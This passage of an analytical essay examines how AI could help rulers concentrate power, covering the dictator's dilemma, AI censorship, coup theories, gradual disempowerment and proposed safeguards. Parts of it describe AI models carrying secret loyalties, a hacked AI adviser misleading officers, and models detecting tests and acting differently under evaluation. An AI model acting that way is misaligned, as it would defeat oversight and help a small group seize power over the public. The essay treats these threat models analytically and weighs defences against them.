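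If Thomson is right, the number of informers in a Polish town depended partly on officers' career prospects, regardless of the local threat. Having more informers also did not necessarily mean that the police learned more. Polish commanders knew that officers sometimes recruited people just to improve their recruitment figures, and in the mid-1950s the commanders dismissed large numbers of informers who produced nothing useful.

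### The dictator's dilemma

Officers who pad their figures and citizens who cheer out of fear both make it harder for a ruler to know what is going on. In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: the more a ruler threatens people, the less they dare to say anything displeasing, so the less the ruler knows about what they think. Wintrobe concluded that the greater a dictator's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

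*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, whom tens of thousands of people cheered in a Bucharest square in 1968. In December 1989 he spoke there again, to a crowd that party officials had assembled. He was visibly shocked when it jeered, and he died within four days.

Gehlbach and colleagues accept that repression hides discontent but question whether it makes rulers less secure. A repressive state also has police and soldiers ready, so it can mobilise them more easily. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see how the public behaves. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces, and the opposition decides whether to challenge. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised the security forces.

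If p is the chance that the ruler is popular and q is the chance that the public cheers an unpopular ruler, then after hearing cheers both sides should put the chance of popularity at

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 40% and the opposition will challenge if it thinks the ruler is more than 40% likely to be unpopular. The table shows what happens after the public cheers.

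| | Mild regime | Moderate regime | Harsh regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people cheer an unpopular ruler | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that the ruler is popular, given cheers | 77% | 53% | 43% |
| Cost of mobilising, as a share of the value of power | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Ruler's best choice | Do nothing | Do nothing and hope | Mobilise |
| Outcome | No challenge | Challenge, which succeeds 47% of the time | No challenge |

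In the mildly repressive regime, public cheering is believable enough to discourage the opposition. In the harsh regime nobody believes it, but force is so easy to mobilise that the ruler does so as a precaution. Only the moderately repressive ruler is in real danger, because cheering no longer deters the opposition and force is still too hard to mobilise as a precaution. Contrary to Wintrobe's conclusion, this ruler could become safer by becoming more repressive.

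A partly competitive election can also help the ruler, since winning a vote he could have lost is more convincing than a cheering crowd. In the example, the moderate ruler could rig the vote just enough to win 74% of the time when unpopular, and the opposition would still accept the result. The ruler's chance of survival after hearing cheers would rise from 53% to 88%.

The model assumes that mobilised forces always succeed. In Leipzig, the forces were in position, with tanks in reserve, and the government still backed down. A harsh ruler who can't rely on the troops may be in as much danger as the moderate one. Fear could also hide the soldiers' doubts, as it hides the public's.

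### Officials who report what their superiors want

Rulers learn about the country largely from officials, who have their own reasons to mislead them. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain based on those figures while millions starved. The Polish informer rolls are a milder example. As Anastasopoulos and Lian note in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Beijing still judges local officials by how well they prevent protests and petitions, which gives them a strong incentive to manipulate the figures.

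Many rulers make this worse by demanding extravagant praise from subordinates as proof of loyalty. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, points out that authoritarian governments try to compensate with petition systems and with opinion polls that only officials may read. Rulers can use such polls to learn about discontent without letting the discontented find out how many others share it.

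### Which staff AI can replace

AI has begun to reduce the number of people a ruler needs for surveillance and censorship. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, and the systems described in Anthropic's report on misuse did the work of teams of analysts. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and longevity. Law (2026) recounts in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that a user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, but the message never arrived.

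Researchers disagree about how far this automation has gone. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that make decisions with no human involved. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist, writes that AI does the first scan but people still judge ambiguous cases. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) found a notable gap between the decisions of automated and human censors in China, and concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users and sorting information. Full automation and human review may coexist, since software can block a known phrase by itself more easily than it can judge a new joke.

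It is also unclear whether AI has saved governments money. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. But that figure predates today's language models.

Replacing soldiers and riot police would matter more, because their refusal can bring down a government. Truex, a political scientist who studies China, describes the worry that AI would free autocracies from the limits set by what people are willing to do to one another. Suppose an order to fire has to pass through five officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one will stop it is 41%. If the ruler can send the order to armed machines through a single operator who is as likely to refuse as each official, the chance falls to 10%.

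Machines could also reduce the number of people a ruler needs to confront a crowd. If one person could supervise 20 armed drones or robots, 400 people could direct a force as large as the one in Leipzig. A ruler could choose 400 people for their loyalty much more carefully than 8,000, and pay them much better. No government has yet put down a mass uprising this way. Machines would still need people to maintain, transport and supply them, but those people would not have to face the crowd.

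### Models trained on fearful speech

AI might also help with the second limit by showing a ruler what people really think. But the political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression hinders this too. People who fear punishment avoid sensitive subjects or write about them in coded language, so developers have few examples of open dissent to train a model on. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

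According to Farrell, Yang tested the idea on censorship, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. The AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises, when accuracy would matter most to the government. More data from Weibo barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, who could write more freely, improved accuracy significantly.

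This makes free countries an unintended source of training data for censors, though Law notes that foreign data only partly makes up for the shortage. Law advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn the coded language people use at home.

Yang's experiment dates from 2023 or earlier. Today's language models are trained on large amounts of uncensored text, including Chinese text from outside China, so their training already includes much of the data that helped in the experiment. They can probably recognise dissent much better than the older systems, although they may still miss a new code word for a while.

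However, recognising dissent does not reveal how common it is. Suppose 60% of a city's million adults dislike the government, but only 5% of them dare to complain online, while 20% of its supporters post praise. There would be 30,000 complaints and 80,000 posts of praise, and a model that classified every post correctly would classify 27% of them as critical. If a crackdown then frightened half of these critics into silence, the figure would fall to 16%, and the ruler might think the crackdown had made the government more popular. A better model would not correct this error, because it would have no posts from the silent critics to classify.

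### Reading opinion from behaviour

A government can look at what people do as well as what they post. It could check who turns off the leader's speech, moves savings abroad, searches for news of a strike or asks a chatbot how to emigrate. Few people can feign loyalty in everything they do. Private messages and chatbot conversations may be particularly revealing, at least until people learn that the police read them.

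Someone has to know what such records mean to estimate support from them. People may move money abroad because they hate the government or because they expect the currency to fall. A government could check its model against anonymous surveys or list experiments, although frightened people may not trust the promise of anonymity. It would need only a reasonably accurate average, not any particular person's opinion, to detect widespread discontent.

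Even a rough measure could be valuable. If the moderate ruler in the earlier example could secretly learn how popular they were, they would mobilise only when unpopular and would never fall. AI could also let the central government bypass dishonest officials, for instance by estimating harvests from satellite images or by reading complaints before a local governor can suppress them. This may be a bigger improvement than inferring citizens' opinions, because the size of a harvest is harder to fake than an opinion.

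Officials could still interfere by choosing which records to supply, marking real complaints as spam or adjusting a model until its reports pleased the leader. If a ruler punishes people for bad news, the staff who run the AI may hide it too. The ruler would also have to believe the results. Jäger's superiors dismissed an accurate warning from a trusted officer, and a leader convinced of being popular could dismiss a computer's warning just as easily.

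### Engineers, suppliers and AI systems

A ruler who relied on AI instead of informers and soldiers would depend on the people who build and run it. They would be far fewer than the informers and soldiers, and harder to replace. Some could leave for work abroad, an option most conscripts don't have.

But an engineer's refusal might achieve less than a soldier's. When a police unit stands aside, the crowd can advance at once, whereas a surveillance system may keep running for months after its engineers resign. Engineers also work far from the victims. A soldier in Leipzig could see the protesters and other soldiers' hesitation, but an engineer who improves a face-matching program may never learn that it led to an arrest.

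Suppliers can refuse too, but a government can often switch to another, as Mali's did after losing access to Claude. A developer also can't withdraw an open-weight model that a government has already downloaded. Chip makers have more influence because few companies can make the most advanced chips, but chips already in a data centre keep working. A supplier could therefore slow the growth of a system more easily than shut it down during an uprising.

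AI systems can also refuse orders, if their developers trained them to. So far this has been a weak obstacle, because users can sometimes get around a refusal by rephrasing the request or retraining an open-weight model. A ruler can also test a model beforehand. Honecker had no safe way to find out whether the Leipzig militia would shoot, but a government could give a model the same order in a thousand simulated protests and replace it if it refused. This would not work if the model detected the tests and behaved differently in them.

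Copies of a model also behave much more alike than soldiers do. If thousands of armed machines ran the same model and it refused an order, the whole force could fail at once. If it obeyed, there might be no one at any gate to act as Jäger did. Anyone able to change the model or its instructions could redirect the whole force, so an engineer with that access could become as dangerous to the ruler as an ambitious general. A cautious ruler might divide control among several teams and have them watch one another. But the teams would then have reasons to hide problems from each other, as rival secret police agencies do, and the system might work less well when the ruler needed it.

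## What the record implies for theories of AI-enabled power concentration

Power concentration means that a small group controls a country or more and nobody else can effectively check it. Several theories describe how AI could bring this about by freeing a few people from depending on everyone else. For example, a ruler whose forces never refused an order would not have had to retreat in Leipzig in 1989. Some of these theories rely heavily on propaganda or surveillance and others hardly at all, so the historical evidence is more relevant to the first group.

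The evidence on propaganda and surveillance is also more relevant to theories about keeping power than to theories about taking it. These are different problems, because a takeover has to overcome existing institutions only once, perhaps within a day, while a ruler who wants to stay in power has to survive every later challenge, including old age. Almost all the evidence comes from governments that already held power. Even Hitler was already chancellor during the radio campaign of early 1933.

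### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group could seize a country in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The main version of the theory has five steps:

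1. AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power.
2. A few people, such as a company's executives or a head of state, gain control of it. They may openly train it to obey them, secretly make it loyal to them, or keep the most capable version for themselves.
3. The army replaces many of its soldiers with machines that AI controls.
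4. The plotters order the machines to seize power, and no other force stops them.
5. The new rulers use AI to replace striking workers, disloyal officials and eventually their own allies.

Hidden loyalties could spread from one AI system to the next. A chief executive whose AI systems did the company's research could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the company could eventually supply one of them to the army. Auditors might miss the loyalty if the company's AI were much better than theirs. According to Forethought, deception of this kind was still basic and easy to detect in April 2025.

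The plotters could also hack the army's machines, or skip the third step by having robots build a private force in secret. All of these versions require machines to do what soldiers might refuse to do, and none requires anyone to win over or monitor the public. The events of 1989 show how much such refusals can matter, but not whether armies will deploy such machines or whom the machines will obey.

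Forethought also describes a slower route that relies on both persuasion and surveillance. An elected leader uses AI to win landslides, watch the public and prosecute opponents selectively until nobody can stop the leader from dissolving the legislature. The leader is unlikely to win landslides if the opposition has equally good AI, so the theory depends on the leader having exclusive access to the best AI. But this route has more precedent in recent years. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), an analysis of how civilian control over AI could fail, notes that democracies now erode more often through leaders who gradually expand their powers than through classic coups.

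In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use and have it tell them that the coup already has broad support. Like the people in Granovetter's crowd, officers could join without approving of the coup, as long as they believed that enough others had joined. The effects of AI persuasion usually fade within months, but this message would come from a source the officers trusted and would have to work for only a few hours.

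### Regimes that never fall

The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or just unlucky, and concluded on the economics site Econlib (2005) that "succession is the key to longevity". The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people live more normally after Mao. To keep up with freer rivals, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders see how people live there, which may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan therefore feared any technology that solved the succession problem, and any movement towards world government.

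*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, divides the path to a lasting totalitarian regime into three stages. A totalitarian government has to emerge, dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself against war, resistance and the deaths of its leaders. AI could help with each stage by giving one country a military advantage, watching for anyone building up power, and pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death, with error-correcting software to keep those goals from drifting.

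Surveillance is essential to the last stage, but mass persuasion may not be. In Caplan's account, the people who most need to keep believing are the few who will inherit power. If an AI system inherited power instead, even those few would not need to believe. But the ruler would have to trust the system completely, with no way to check what it did after the ruler died.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. The two estimates define the outcome differently, but they are close if the risk is the same in every century, since Caplan's figure is then about 0.5% per century. Both are largely guesswork. 80,000 Hours gives a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to use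 it only a 5% chance of success. Raising that guess to 25% would make the final estimate five times as large.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictatorship has to staff its security forces.

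If AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, companies and governments that keep employing people will fall behind those that don't. As wages and income tax revenue shrink, governments will rely more on AI profits and have less reason to educate people or keep them content. Automated police could also make protest less threatening to governments. Companies that profit from the change can speed it up by using their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People end up unable to reverse the result, even if everyone is following ordinary incentives.

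This theory doesn't require mass persuasion or surveillance, though either could weaken resistance. The process it describes also doesn't always end in power concentration as defined here. A small elite could end up in control, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider it possible that power will pass to AI systems that no human effectively controls. Hadshar described the version with an elite in an interview with Qureshi. Elections, laws and the right to strike could all formally survive but no longer have much effect.

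The main historical parallel is with states that depend on oil revenue. They need less tax from their citizens and are often less accountable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so existing institutions seem to matter too. Xu's study of Chinese surveillance offers some further support, because counties that could identify their opponents more easily seem to have limited welfare spending. In neither case could the government do without its people's work altogether.

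A country or company might also outgrow everyone else, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would produce more than half of all output within five years and 99% after about 25. Other countries would have several years to respond, but their share of output, and with it their ability to respond, would shrink each year.

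Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that theories of gradual decline leave out conflict. They describe how each loss of influence leads to another, but not how people who see this happening might organise against it. People may react well before AI does what they expect, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on it.

The record supports this objection up to a point. East Germans resisted in large numbers despite close surveillance, and so did Chinese people under lockdown. But both states still needed their citizens' work and needed other people to police them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will be most effective early, before the losses are severe enough to make most people resist.

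### Persuasion as the main danger

In another theory, AI can concentrate power by controlling what people believe, even if it never helps anyone win a battle or replace a worker. People come to rely on AI assistants and companions, and trust them more than friends or newspapers on questions they can't check themselves. They use them so often that the influence never has time to fade. Parents, churches and political movements choose assistants that share their views, partly to protect their children from other views. The ideologies that best retain their members then spread at the expense of the others.

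Society might split into groups that can no longer reason with one another. Or a government that controlled AI assistants could keep its population's beliefs from changing and remain in power indefinitely. Developers might contribute unintentionally, since an assistant trained to please its users will learn to tell them what they already think.

Recent experiments have weakened one reason to doubt this theory, that short political conversations seemed to change few minds. The theory's central claim, that influence accumulates over months of reliance, has much less support. Eight weeks of hidden arguments from an everyday chatbot had almost no effect. The closest historical parallel, the lasting anti-Semitism of Germans who grew up under Nazism, suggests that the theory applies best to children and to governments that already control every other source of information.

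### What each theory depends on

| Theory | Where it needs mass persuasion | Where it needs surveillance | Where AI only has to replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup with AI | Nowhere | Helps afterwards, to find resistance | Soldiers who might refuse; later, officials and strikers |
| Gradual takeover by an elected leader | Winning large majorities | Choosing which opponents to prosecute | Officials who might refuse or leak |
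| Permanent totalitarian regime | Perhaps in its rise to power | Spotting rivals at home and abroad | Successors who might change course |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nowhere, though it weakens resistance | Nowhere, though it weakens resistance | Workers, taxpayers, police and officials |
| Persuasion as the main danger | Almost every step | Helps to measure and refine the messages | Nowhere |

Evidence that propaganda has limited power is therefore a good reason to doubt the last theory and the landslide elections in the second, but not to doubt that a small group could stage a coup with obedient machines.

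The next table shows what AI does to the limits that restrained earlier rulers.

| Limit | Effect of AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing messages and reading files | Largely removed | Strong: current prices, and systems already in use |
| Credibility of state messages | Weakened | Moderate: large experiments, but all in democracies |
| Public attention | Mostly unchanged so far | Moderate: usage figures and one eight-week trial |
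| Staffing of surveillance and censorship | Weakened | Moderate: Chinese police hiring and several documented cases |
| False positives | Weakened | Weak: mostly calculation, with few published error rates |
| Defection by security forces | Unknown; removed if obedient machines replace them | Very weak: no mass uprising has yet tested it |
| Bad information | Weakened where officials lie; unknown where citizens hide their views | Weak: models and one study of censorship |
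| Succession | Unknown | None beyond argument |
| Foreign rivals | Unknown | None beyond argument |

The evidence is strongest on the limits that affect propaganda and office work. It is weakest on defection, succession and foreign rivals, which matter most to the theories of coups and permanent regimes.

### How far the past is a guide

Predictions of chatbots' effects based on the history of broadcasting would probably have been too low. In experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot usually moved opinions more than political advertising does. The record offered no way to estimate this effect because one-to-one argument by a tireless, well-informed speaker had never been available on this scale.

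The obstacles that limited older propaganda, such as inattention and distrust of the source, have changed less than the size of propaganda's effects. The record therefore seems a better guide to what makes persuasion and surveillance succeed or fail than to how large their effects will be.

The record is a poor guide to AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, which is what Forethought's theory assumes. No government has ever had such AI, so we can't infer from past failures or successes whether a future attempt would work. 80,000 Hours accepts that there may be a low limit on how persuasive anything can be, but there may be no such limit on hacking or weapons.

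A theory that requires many steps can look less likely than it is. Suppose a coup requires five steps, each with a 90% chance of success if there is an AI breakthrough and a 20% chance if there isn't. If the breakthrough has a 30% chance of happening, each step has a 41% chance overall. Treating the steps as independent gives about a 1% chance that all five succeed. The correct figure is about 18%, because the breakthrough would help with every step. These numbers are invented, but the same advances in AI could plausibly weaken several historical limits together.

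AI can also do serious harm before it becomes that powerful. Sania and colleagues conclude that the features that help governments repress people, such as merged databases and weak oversight, don't depend on highly accurate or advanced AI. An elected leader might be able to concentrate power without a robot army, by using today's systems to harass journalists and opposition donors.

### Limits on combining data

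If a slow takeover or a permanent regime depends on surveillance, one safeguard is to keep tax records, phone data, camera images and medical files with separate organizations, and to require a court's permission to link them. China's Golden Shield and the system in Mali both became useful to the police by combining scattered records.

One objection is that linked records also help to catch fraudsters and terrorists. Fear of AI-assisted attacks may increase the demand for such monitoring. Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent global catastrophes could be "paving the way" for totalitarianism, which might be worse than the catastrophes. 80,000 Hours agrees that the danger is serious but thinks strong international institutions may still be necessary. It isn't sure how to weigh the danger against the need.

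A determined ruler could also repeal the rules, and software could then merge the files quickly. But the rules would still force the ruler to act openly and get several agencies to cooperate, which would give opponents some warning. The rules would do almost nothing to stop a military coup.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests a broader limit. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. His list of tools of oppression includes mass surveillance, years of personalised propaganda, swarms of autonomous weapons and AI strategic advisers. Democracies would find it much harder to give up the last two while a rival is building them.

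### Checks on whom AI systems obey

The theory of AI-enabled coups leads to different safeguards. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law rather than just obey whoever is in charge, and arranging military command so that no one person can direct enough machines to stage a coup. Independent auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, with access to the model's training data and preferably the code that produced it. Security at AI companies would have to be effective even against their own senior executives.

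The law may be least clear in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most. A president and a court may each claim to have the law on their side, and an army may not want machines that decide between them. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law before acting. In an established dictatorship, machines that followed the law would enforce the dictator's laws.

Requiring several people to approve an order helps only if they are independent. Suppose three officials must all approve the use of armed machines at home, and each has a 30% chance of approving an illegal order. The chance that all three approve is about 3%. If the ruler has appointed loyalists who each have a 90% chance of approving, that chance rises to about 73%.

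Buying military AI from several companies has a similar weakness. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that dividing power in this way works only if no single coalition can block every means of recovery. Suppose a country could stop a rogue system in three ways: by shutting down data centres, which requires companies A and B; by installing a replacement, which requires B and C; or by sending in human troops under general D. Company B and the general could together block all three. If the troops also relied on B for their communications, B could block all three alone, even though the government appeared to have three independent safeguards against a coup.

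A 2026 survey of the problem, also called *Extreme power concentration*, adds that democracies have prevented coups more through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people able to refuse than by setting armed forces against one another. It suggests giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check each other, but if those systems replaced the people, the professional norms would be lost too.

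Leaders who want power may also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The second argument is plausible for an executive who never planned a coup, but much less so for someone already willing to break the law.

### Rival sources and rival powers

If persuasion is the main danger, people need assistants from competing developers, and outsiders need the right to test those assistants for slant. A mandatory government filter for manipulative messages would let whoever ran it decide what everyone else could read. Competition avoids this problem, though it won't help much if people choose whichever assistant agrees with them.

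80,000 Hours and Forethought also want developers to share their most capable AI widely where that is safe, so that no small group has a large advantage. But some of the same capabilities could help people build biological weapons. Developers could instead give access only to legislators, auditors and several government agencies, but this would leave power in fairly few hands. Stricter government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by executives harder but one by officials easier.

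In Caplan's theory, free foreign rivals are what eventually undermine a totalitarian state, but in the theory of gradual disempowerment, rivalry between countries is one of the main reasons governments replace people with AI. A treaty that slowed the replacement without creating a world government would address both concerns, but each country would have to be confident that the others were complying.

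### Keeping people able to refuse

The most direct response to AI replacing human cooperation is to keep some of that cooperation necessary. A law could reserve arrests for human officers, sentencing for human judges and any use of force against citizens for human soldiers. Governments could also keep enough people working in essential services that a strike would disrupt them.

A rule requiring officials to check AI systems would cost money, and people don't always refuse orders when they should, as when soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing in 1989. Officials may also approve whatever the AI recommends, so the rule would have to give them the time, information and legal protection to say no.

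Military competition is a stronger objection, because a country that insisted on human soldiers could lose a war to one that didn't. A narrower rule, allowing autonomous weapons abroad but not at home, would weaken the military less. But a drone built for a foreign war can also patrol the capital, so the rule would need physical or technical barriers as well as legal ones. Public pressure of the kind Jedlička expects could persuade governments to build those barriers, provided it came while governments still depended on the people applying it.
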